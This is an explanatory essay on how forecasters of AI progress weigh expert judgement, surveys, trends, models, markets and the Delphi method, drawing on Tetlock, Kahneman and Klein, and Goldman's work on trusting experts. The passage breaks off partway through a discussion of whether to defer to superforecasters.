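# Expert Judgement and Diverse Methods as Sources for Forecasts about AI

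## What sources can a forecaster of AI draw on?

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or of what will follow from those abilities. Forecasters draw on people's opinions, trends in data, models, surveys and market prices, but they disagree about which kinds of source deserve weight. Some rely on a few people they trust, while others compare many methods and viewpoints. The choice matters because estimates of nearly the same event can differ by decades depending on the source.

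A useful question for comparing sources is when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call such an AI a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Roughly, an AI qualifies if a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Few other forecasters have asked about exactly this event, and most existing forecasts are about similar events.

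### One question, many sources

The simplest source is one person's expert judgement, which is an estimate that others rely on because of the person's knowledge or record, and that does not come from an explicit calculation. For example, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance that AI research will run with no humans involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a leading AI company, reviewed the public evidence before giving this number but did not use a formula to calculate it.

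A reader who adopts Clark's estimate of 60% because it is Clark's, without checking the reasons, is deferring to Clark. Deference can also be partial. If a reader's own reasoning leads them to 30%, that is their independent impression, meaning what they would believe before adjusting for what others think. If they then move to 45% on hearing Clark's estimate, they have deferred halfway.

A survey can collect judgements from many domain experts, people with specialist knowledge of the subject of the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

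Superforecasters are people, often without specialist knowledge, who have forecast accurately on many short-run questions. The original group came from the top 2% of entrants in a tournament run in the 2010s by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. A superforecaster can also be a domain expert, but that expertise does not always make their forecasts more accurate. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes Marc Koehler, a former US diplomat who had worked on China for years. He reached the top 2%, but at first he did worse on questions about China than on those about Africa.

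The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a panel including both groups. The panel forecast when AI would be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and in that case expected it in 2047. The median expert said 2050. This bar requires less skill than replacing the best AI researchers but covers a far wider range of work, which may explain part of the difference from Clark's forecast. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than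 AI experts did.

A forecaster can also extend a trend. In the best-known success of this method, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted in 1995 that a program would surpass the human champion in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020).

The data on AI research are newer. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two figures climbs five points a month and reaches 100% around November 2027. Lifland and colleagues also arrive at late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automation. But an exponential curve through the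 same two points reaches 100% in October 2026, which has already passed. Extrapolating a trend therefore takes more judgement than it seems to, because the forecaster has to choose the curve and decide whether "100% with high-level supervision" amounts to replacing the best researchers.

The outside view is an estimate based on how often similar cases, called the reference class, turned out a certain way. Past technologies are the usual reference class for AI, and electricity is the usual example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. If the same lag applies to AI and starts in 2025, when AI began to take over coding at Anthropic, comparable gains would come between 2045 and 2065.

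The electricity case is only loosely comparable to AI, however. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants, whereas at Anthropic the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. A single case also cannot show how often such changes happen. Electrification is better evidence of how slowly a whole economy reorganises than of when one laboratory could do without its researchers.

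The inside view is an estimate that a forecaster derives from how the particular case works. Its most developed form is a model built from parts. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, maintains one for AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the model handles an earlier milestone, AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model requires an estimate of how much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) such an AI would take.

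At first the team derived that figure from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. They admit that nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. In August 2026 they added two other ways of setting the figure, one based on company revenue and one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method uses the excess over normal speed, which is 0.5 if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI. The team estimates how quickly that excess doubles and projects the doubling forward until it reaches the level that full automation of coding would imply.

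By November the model needed correcting. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speedup, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

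How a forecaster cuts a question into parts can matter as much as the numbers that go in. Hickman used two breakdowns of another question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The first had six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.80 ≈ 16.1%.

The second asked whether AI would have the motive, the means and the opportunity, and whether all three would coincide:

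0.304 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 1.7%.

One person had produced two answers to the same question that differed by a factor of almost ten. Hickman advises breaking the question down in several ways, averaging the results, and continuing to listen to intuition.

Markets and forecasting platforms turn many people's estimates into a single number that changes as the estimates change. Pooling means combining several probabilities into one by a stated rule, the simplest of which is to average them. A market price combines traders' estimates in a similar way. In March 2026, the price on Manifold's market *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* implied a 60% chance before 2030 and 84% before 2040. The market is small, its traders use play money, and it compares AI with the average researcher working without AI, which is an easier target than the best researcher. Sarma and colleagues report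 that on Metaculus, where users submit probabilities instead of trading, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has to define AGI more narrowly than most people would so that someone can eventually settle the question.

A scenario is a dated story about how events could unfold. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, drawing on trends, wargames and comments from experts. In their scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That was their most likely single year, but their medians were later, which can happen when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Readers often mistook 2027 for their central estimate.

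Forecasters can also check a scenario partway through if it includes enough numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that estimate to about 75%.

AI systems are a recent addition to these sources. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes language models inside programs that guide them through a long research process before they give a probability. A forecaster who consults these systems has to decide how far to defer to them, as with any other adviser.

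### Keeping score

A forecaster needs a measure of accuracy to compare sources. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. The Brier score for a single question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better.

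A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The squaring rewards honesty. If the event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Setting *q* above or below *p* therefore worsens the expected score.

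A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. If half of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 0.5 to all of them has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster who says 0.9 on 50 questions, of which 45 come true, and 0.1 on the other 50, of which 5 do, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.09. The second forecaster has higher resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, named calibration and resolution as the two properties of good forecasting at a conference.

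It takes a long run of questions to tell forecasters' skill from luck. In a pilot study by METR (2025), the median forecast of the chance that AI progress would speed up at least threefold before 2029 was 20% among 8 experts and 8% among 10 superforecasters. The two medians will have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.85 if this happens, and 0.04 and 0.006 if it does not, where lower is better. One group will score better either way, but this result alone would not show that it was more skilled, since an event with a true chance of 8% does sometimes happen.

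### Many methods, many people

Arguments about sources often conflate whether to use one method or many with whether to consult few people or many. Method pluralism means using several kinds of forecasting method on the same question, such as a trend, a reference class and a model. Viewpoint pluralism means drawing on people with different assumptions, disciplines or values. The number of people consulted can be a misleading guide to this diversity, since a large crowd from one profession may lack it and a small group sometimes has it. For example, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with only 25 leading researchers, but the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading AI companies.

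The number of people behind a forecast does not determine the number of methods. Lifland and colleagues, a team of six, presented several extrapolations, with answers from mid-2027 to mid-2028, alongside their model built from parts. Grace and colleagues used one method, a survey of thousands of people, but they call in their introduction for combining surveys with trends, reference classes, economic models and markets. Many people forecast on Metaculus, but the number of methods they use is unknown because they need not explain how they reached their numbers.

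The case for using many forecasting methods can itself rest on the judgement of a few experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers, and then respond again. The fifteen experts who took part wanted forecasters of AI to consider a wide variety of methods.

Counting methods also overstates how many independent methods there are when they share an input. The February 2027 date depends on METR's estimate of current progress, and METR guessed that "perhaps" 80% of the speed-up was due to AI, so the model itself includes expert judgement.

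### Why AI makes the choice hard

Weather and election forecasters can look up which sources did well in hundreds of earlier cases, but AI forecasters have few comparable cases. For decades, a rating scale measured chess programs' progress toward a clear target, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that no such measure exists for machine intelligence in general. No one has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, since it has never arrived. Domain experts know the technology, but Sarma and colleagues consider this missing record the most important limit on what surveys of them can show.

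AI also changes faster than some sources are updated. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. An estimate from a 2023 survey may therefore be a poor guide now, even if it was reasonable at the time. This is a reason to favour sources that update quickly, such as markets, trends and individuals who publish often.

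Many outcomes people care about are far in the future. Nobody can compute a Brier score for a 2047 forecast until the question resolves, and traders have little reason to tie up money for 20 years to correct a wrong price. Analysts can test an expert on seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know, but skill on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events.

Finally, many of the people who know most about AI have a stake in what is forecast. Companies that spend the most on AI also tend to announce the earliest dates, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the spending and the forecasts can reinforce each other without either confirming the other. Concern for reputation, meanwhile, encourages forecasters to be vague. Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School audience that high-status forecasters gain little from giving explicit numbers and lose standing if they are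 wrong.

Forecasters would still lose a lot by discarding sources with a stake in AI, because those sources hold the data. One of the most concrete trend forecasts rests on the rise from 1% to 26%, which Anthropic reported about its own work. A forecaster who distrusts Clark's 60% as an insider's opinion has to decide how far to distrust those figures too.

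## Why should an expert's opinion count as evidence about the future?

A reader who defers to Clark's 60% treats Clark's belief as a reason to believe the same thing. In physics that would be a weak reason, because a physicist can usually measure or derive the answer instead. The classic defence of using opinions where neither is possible is *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959), by Helmer and Rescher, two philosophers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force.

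### Predicting without a law

They opposed the covering-law model, which Hempel (1962) describes in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*. An astronomer explains a past eclipse by deriving it from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth, and predicts the next one by doing the same derivation in advance. On this model, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. Hempel also allowed for statistical laws, which make an event probable instead of certain, but a forecaster with no laws of either kind has nothing to derive a prediction from.

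Helmer and Rescher replied that many respectable fields are in that position, including engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences, which they called "inexact". People in these fields work with quasi-laws, which are generalisations that usually hold and that people can keep despite an exception if someone can explain it. In AI, for example, language models improve when developers train them with more computing power. If a larger model turned out worse, engineers could keep the generalisation as long as they could trace the failure to, say, faulty data. *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, an article on Helmer's work, lists as one of his main theses that quasi-laws can be treated like the natural laws of physics.

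A prediction only has to make one outcome more credible than the alternatives, whereas a good explanation should leave little doubt about why this event happened and not another. A doctor who cannot explain why a patient fell ill may still have good grounds for expecting a recovery. If the two tasks have different standards, a forecaster does not need a covering law just because an explanation would need one.

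For Helmer and Rescher, the grounds for the prediction come from the expert's background knowledge. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so the expert can use it but cannot fully state it. An engineer who has watched hundreds of attempts to train AI models may sense that a new method will fail but be unable to list the reasons. Asking the engineer for a probability draws on this knowledge, which an explicit model would leave out. *Delphi technique* (McKiernan, 2007) reports that the founders of the Delphi method similarly considered expert opinion a legitimate source of data while a field is still developing its laws.

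On this account, an expert resembles a measuring instrument. People can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works if they have checked its readings. Helmer and Rescher therefore asked that, besides having credentials, an expert give probabilities that are consistent and fairly stable but change when relevant evidence arrives. The expert should also have a good record, which they proposed to score in two ways. "Reliability" is how often the expert gave the highest probability to the outcome that then occurred. "Accuracy" is what forecasters now call calibration.

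They saw that a forecaster can get a high reliability score without any expertise. Where the weather rarely changes, anyone can do well by predicting that tomorrow will be like today. An expert therefore has to predict more accurately than a layperson, and preferably more accurately than someone with general knowledge of the field. Similarly, someone who had predicted every January that AGI would not arrive that year would have a perfect record so far, without knowing anything about AI.

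The argument's weak point is its dependence on this record. Without one, an outsider cannot tell tacit knowledge from tacit prejudice, since the expert cannot fully state either. Even a good record, for instance on seed questions, justifies trust only on similar questions.

### Turning opinions into a procedure

Even if expert opinion is evidence, equally qualified experts often disagree. Helmer and a RAND colleague, Norman Dalkey, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to get a usable answer from a group of experts who disagree. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) classifies what the experts provide as "opinion", which has more support than speculation but less than knowledge. He also warns that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one member, so whether it does better than an individual depends on the way its answers are combined.

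In a Delphi exercise, the organisers send each expert the same questionnaire. Participants answer anonymously, which limits the influence of rank and of whoever talks most. The organisers then send everyone a summary, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Participants can revise their answers after seeing it, and the median of the last round becomes the group's answer. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe, 2001) describes the full version, in which people with extreme answers also explain them in writing and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

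Dalkey's team tested the method in 1968 in ten or eleven experiments (Dalkey gives both numbers) on groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. A typical session had 20 questions with numerical answers that the students could estimate but did not know, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The team knew the answers, so it could measure the error of every estimate.

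Across 220 questions, feedback moved the group's median closer to the truth on 89, further away on 51, and left it unchanged on 80. When the median changed, it improved about 64% of the time. Rethinking without feedback did not produce this gain. One group that answered again a day later improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. Sharing the students' reasons as well as their numbers brought no further improvement, although the students had no new facts to offer one another.

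Dalkey also compared Delphi questionnaires with face-to-face discussion. In one experiment with two groups of five, the questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of 20 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dalkey cites a study by Campbell that tested Delphi on real forecasts, with graduate students making short-range predictions of 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the groups free to use any method on 2. When the Delphi groups then met to discuss some of the indices, most of their answers got worse.

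The improvement came largely from who changed their minds. Students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who moved, and the movers shifted towards the group. Suppose that three forecasters hold firm at 2030 for some AI milestone while two others say 2045 and 2050. The average is 2037. If the two outliers move halfway towards it, the new average is about 2035, which is closer to the truth if the milestone arrives in 2030 but further from it if the milestone arrives in 2050. Delphi therefore helps when the people who hold firm know more, as they tended to among the students but may not among AI experts.

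### What disagreement and confidence revealed

First answers to the same question often differed by orders of magnitude, and Dalkey examined whether a wider spread went with a larger error in the median answer. The correlation across individual questions was weak, at 0.26, but when he grouped questions by spread, the average error rose almost linearly with the spread.

Close agreement within a group was weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed. If 14 people's answers scatter randomly around the truth, their median will miss it by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. Dalkey's groups missed by more than this, so their members shared a bias. Feedback made the bias harder to see, because between the first and second rounds it narrowed the spread of answers proportionally more than it reduced the error. A forecaster who reads the final spread of a Delphi exercise as a margin of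 error will be overconfident. The spread before anyone saw the others' answers is a better guide.

A RAND experiment by Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964), reported in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, used self-ratings of competence to compute a consensus. Dalkey's team later asked students to rate their confidence or competence, generally from 1 to 5, and found that those who rated themselves highly never did better than the whole group. However, the group's average rating for a question did track its error on that question.

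A group's level of agreement and its self-ratings indicated accuracy better together than either did alone. Where a group agreed closely and gave itself ratings of 3 or more, its median was off by a factor of about 1.15 on average. Where answers were widely spread and the average rating was below 2, the median was off by a factor of up to about 5.5. An organiser of an AI survey could easily collect both measures. A panel might agree on next year's benchmark scores and rate itself highly, but disagree widely about the date of AGI and rate itself poorly. Readers would then have reason to trust the first median more than the second.

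Results from students estimating numbers of telephones may not carry over to experts forecasting AI. Dalkey reports similar patterns in experiments with short-range predictions, but wanted better-controlled tests to confirm them. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Rowe points out that laboratory versions usually omit the written justifications and stop after one or two rounds of revision, which limits what they show about the full method. This applies to Dalkey's successes as well as to others' failures. The experiments suggest that anonymous feedback usually improves a group's median a little but leaves shared errors mostly in place.

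### When agreement hides the problem

In a chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), Ian Mitroff and Murray Turoff raised a deeper objection to Delphi, that its users typically measure the validity of the group's judgement by how far the experts agree. The answers that survive may be compromises rather than the best ones, and they may lack what was valuable in the extreme positions. Agreement can also stifle debate when people need it most.

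The criticism applies more to common uses of Delphi than to Dalkey, who had himself found that experts' answers converged more than they improved in accuracy. It also raises the question of what, other than agreement, could validate a forecast. Mitroff and Turoff described five approaches, each named after a philosopher. Clark's forecast about AI research without humans by the end of 2028 can illustrate all five.

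A Lockean, named after John Locke, starts with observations and accepts a claim when enough competent observers agree. A Lockean would collect figures such as Anthropic's on how much of its research AI completes with only high-level supervision, then ask a panel of researchers whether 60% sounded right. This approach takes in a lot of evidence, but the observations depend on earlier judgements, since someone had to decide what counted as "high-level supervision" before measuring the share.

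A Leibnizian, after Gottfried Leibniz, wants a forecast derived from a clear model, regardless of how many people agree with it. For AI, a forecaster could assume a growth rate for effective compute and a threshold at which AI can do all research, then calculate the chance of crossing that threshold by 2028. Readers can inspect every step, but the result is only as good as the assumptions. These can be uncertain, as the AI Futures Project's trouble in finding a threshold for automated coding shows.

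A Kantian holds that theory and data depend on each other, and so builds at least two models and gathers the data each requires. One model might treat research as a collection of tasks and use data on automation. Another might treat research as limited by the computing power available for experiments and use data on how laboratories allocate it. If both gave about 60%, the forecast would look more reliable than if only one did. Mitroff and Turoff saw the need for this approach in the dispute over *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which projected the world economy's future with a computer model. Its defenders pointed to the model's richness and its critics to statistics, but neither was enough to settle the dispute alone.

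A Hegelian, after G. W. F. Hegel, interprets the same data through two opposed theories. An advocate of early automation would read the rise in Anthropic's figure from 1% to 26% as the start of a rapid increase. An opponent would say that AI had finished the easiest quarter of the work and that the rest needed judgement it lacked. The figures are compatible with both views. The debate shows that the forecast depends on an assumption about how much harder the remaining work is than the work already automated.

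A Singerian, named after the American philosopher Edgar Singer, asks whether the forecast answers the right question. A government worried about the speed of AI progress may find "no humans involved" too strict a criterion, since research could accelerate enormously with a few people still involved. The Singerian also treats the forecaster as part of the inquiry and would ask how working at Anthropic affects which events seem important to Clark. Notes on Linstone (1981), *The Multiple Perspective Concept*, describe this approach as pragmatic and as an inquiry into the other methods of inquiry.

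Mitroff and Turoff thought none of the five was best for everything. Lockean agreement suits well-structured problems, and conflict wastes time when a problem has a clear answer. Linstone and Turoff, in their *Introduction* to the book's philosophical chapters, call Helmer and Rescher's foundation largely Lockean and consider it very adequate for typical technology forecasts. Forecasts about automating AI research are a harder case, because people disagree about both what the event would consist of and when it will happen.

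A Delphi exercise does not have to aim for consensus. Turoff designed a "Policy Delphi" to draw out the best arguments for and against each option. McKiernan classifies even the original method as Hegelian, on the grounds that it gathers conflicting opinions and synthesises them. That seems too generous to the conventional version, which sends participants the group's median and so encourages them to move towards it. A Hegelian would instead ask someone to build the strongest case against the median.

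### Do experts have the record they need?

Helmer and Rescher's argument requires experts to outperform a simple rule, and Philip Tetlock tested whether they do. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasting tournaments that he ran between 1984 and 2003. In them, 284 experts made 28,000 predictions, according to his own summary, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, or about 29,000, according to a later article, *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). The experts included professors, journalists and government officials, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian.

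The questions had answers that Tetlock could later check. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives examples such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether there would be open war on the Korean peninsula. Because the experts gave probabilities, Tetlock could score their calibration and resolution.

The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same, much like forecasting that tomorrow's weather will match today's. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin, and that specialist knowledge raised confidence more than accuracy. The experts with the highest media profiles tended to do worse than their less prominent colleagues, so choosing advisers by how often they appear in the news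 may select for poor forecasts.

The averages concealed a difference in how experts thought. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting ones. Foxes did better on both of Tetlock's measures. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Collins reports that in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59% as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, while hedgehogs moved 19% as far. If the rule called for a drop from 60% to 30%, a typical fox would stop at about 42% and a typical hedgehog at about 54%.

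This finding complicates the case for Delphi. The method improved the answers of Dalkey's students because those who held firm were better informed. Among Tetlock's experts, those who were slowest to change their minds after a surprise were less accurate. Seeing a group median is different from being surprised by an event, but a panel of stubborn hedgehogs and flexible foxes could still converge on the wrong answer.

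Tetlock's results are strong evidence against trusting experts because of their credentials. They are weaker evidence against Helmer and Rescher, who wanted to know an expert's record before relying on the expert. Cato Unbound warns against using Tetlock's study to dismiss expertise altogether. The study also covered politics and economics, and Todd found that AI experts have since underestimated AI progress by less than superforecasters have. Whether expertise helps seems to depend on the subject.

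### Which AI questions can experts learn to answer?

Daniel Kahneman had spent a career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters whose quick judgements were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with good feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where a player can learn the odds. Stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters do badly, however long they have worked, because they lack stable cues.

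Kahneman and Klein added that a person's confidence is a poor sign that the conditions hold. Dalkey likewise failed to identify better estimators by their self-ratings. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude that poor probability judgements are common where "learnability" is low, meaning that experts lack relevant background data, feedback on outcomes, or both.

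Experts can learn to answer some questions about AI through experience. A researcher who runs many small training experiments sees each result soon afterwards, and can develop a sense of which changes will improve a model. Tacit knowledge is most plausible in cases like this, because the researcher has had the chance to acquire it.

Forecasting benchmark scores a few months ahead is a mixed case. Feedback is quick and public, but most AI researchers do not practise making such forecasts and checking them. The pace of progress can also change. What the panel forecast for 2030 on hard programming problems happened almost at once. People who formed their expectations in a slower period may now underestimate the pace.

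Forecasting the date when AI could replace the best human researchers meets neither condition. There are no earlier instances from which anyone could learn the cues, and feedback will arrive only once, too late to train anyone's judgement. An AI-caused catastrophe that ended humanity would provide no usable feedback. Years spent building AI systems do not make up for this, because Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others. Someone who knows how to train a model may not be able to predict when a whole research staff will become unnecessary.

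An expert can still contribute to such a forecast by estimating the parts that can be learned, such as how often AI-written experiments now fail or how much checking they need. Someone else can then combine those estimates in an explicit calculation, where others can dispute the assumptions about things no one has had the chance to learn.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, but experts also offer arguments and information, and both are good reasons to listen to them. Clark's essay reviews public evidence that a reader can examine, and people inside AI companies may know about results that outsiders have not seen. A reader who finds Clark's evidence persuasive has a reason to raise their own estimate, whether or not Clark's intuition about the date is reliable.

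## How can an outsider decide which experts to trust?

Readers can check evidence like Clark's only if they understand it, and many will also meet well-qualified people who disagree with Clark. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether someone can have good reasons to trust one expert over a rival while remaining a novice.

The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that the layperson can still have reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. For example, a patient who cannot follow a diagnosis may know that the doctor's earlier patients recovered.

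Goldman also distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". A strong expert has many true beliefs about a field's main questions and can use them to answer new ones. A weak expert knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Many AI researchers are at least weak experts on when AI could replace the best human researchers. Nobody can yet show that they are a strong expert on this question, because nobody knows the answer.

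### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices find it hard to judge experts by their arguments because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can still follow how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point a rival makes, and the rival never rebuts theirs, the first expert probably knows more. Goldman considers this evidence legitimate but delicate, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are.

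Appraisals include degrees, professional accreditation and the opinions of "meta-experts", people who judge other experts. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning therefore shows that other machine-learning researchers approve of the holder's training, but it is not evidence of skill at predicting dates.

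Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs to show how interests can bias experts. Among reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing between them, the novice should trust the second expert. A bias shared across a whole field is harder to detect, because the colleagues who might expose it have it too.

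Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can check them even in a field they don't understand, because the right answers can become obvious later. Few people could work out today whether the Sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it is. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have a method that others lack, especially if each question had so many possible answers that guessing would rarely work. Novices can then extend some trust to the people this expert trained or vouches for.

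In AI, novices can so far apply this test only to short-range forecasts, such as forecasts of benchmark scores. Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally know the track records they need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that looking for signs of reliability will not consistently lead a novice to a better-justified judgement.

### When agreement adds something

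Counting how many people hold a view can mislead an outsider, because they may all be deferring to one person. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

The mathematics shows why. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H. By Bayes' rule, a novice who learns this should multiply their odds on H by

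P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the novice should multiply the odds again, by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

If expert Y is just as likely to agree with expert X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right. This can happen even if Y doesn't always agree with X.

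For example, take the claim that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers by the end of 2028, and a novice who starts at 50%. Suppose that X would believe the claim with 80% probability if it were true and 40% if it were false. X's belief doubles the odds, which takes the novice to 67%. What Y's agreement adds depends on how Y came to agree:

| How Y reached the same belief | Chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true | Chance that Y agrees with X if it is false | Novice's new probability |
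|---|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats X | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| Checks X's reasons and sometimes rejects them | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Works separately and is as reliable as X | 80% | 40% | 80% |

When expert Y agrees with expert X, the agreement adds support for X's view if Y reached it at least partly independently. Y can do this by gathering separate evidence, or by examining X's reasons closely enough that Y might have rejected them. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

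The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing either way should assume that experts' judgements are independent of each other. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often have a common influence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Hadshar describes, may be an example. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the likelihood of various catastrophes. One forecaster later suspected that many entrants had seen the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI in the background documents, taken it as the alarmist view, and not dared to go above it. If so, the 169 entrants supplied far fewer than 169 independent judgements.

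In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that non-independent agreement is always worthless. Even a follower's agreement is informative, at least when followers choose their leaders well. If careful people tend to follow reliable experts, an expert will attract more followers in the cases where the expert is right, so a follower's agreement is some evidence for the expert's view. To use this evidence, a novice would need to know how the followers chose.

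### The dispute over superforecasters

In 2026, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that superforecasters' opinions about AI and its risks should barely change one's own view. He gave four possible reasons to defer to someone and argued that none applies to superforecasters.

One reason to trust an expert is a visibly good record in the exact domain in question, since people who are right about their own subject often have wild views about others. Larsen pointed out that superforecasters have repeatedly and heavily underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In a public contest to forecast AI in 2025, the leading entrants whom Larsen recognised were specialists in AI risk. Larsen admitted that recognising names is a biased way to check, and did not know whether any superforecasters had entered.

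Larsen would also defer to people whose field selects strongly for being right. Mathematicians can check one another's proofs, so someone who succeeds in mathematics is very probably reliable about it. Larsen trusts historians on plain historical facts for a similar reason, but is less inclined to defer to philosophers or psychologists, whose claims are harder to verify. Larsen thinks superforecasters are selected much less strongly than mathematicians, and that their poor record on AI outweighs this selection.

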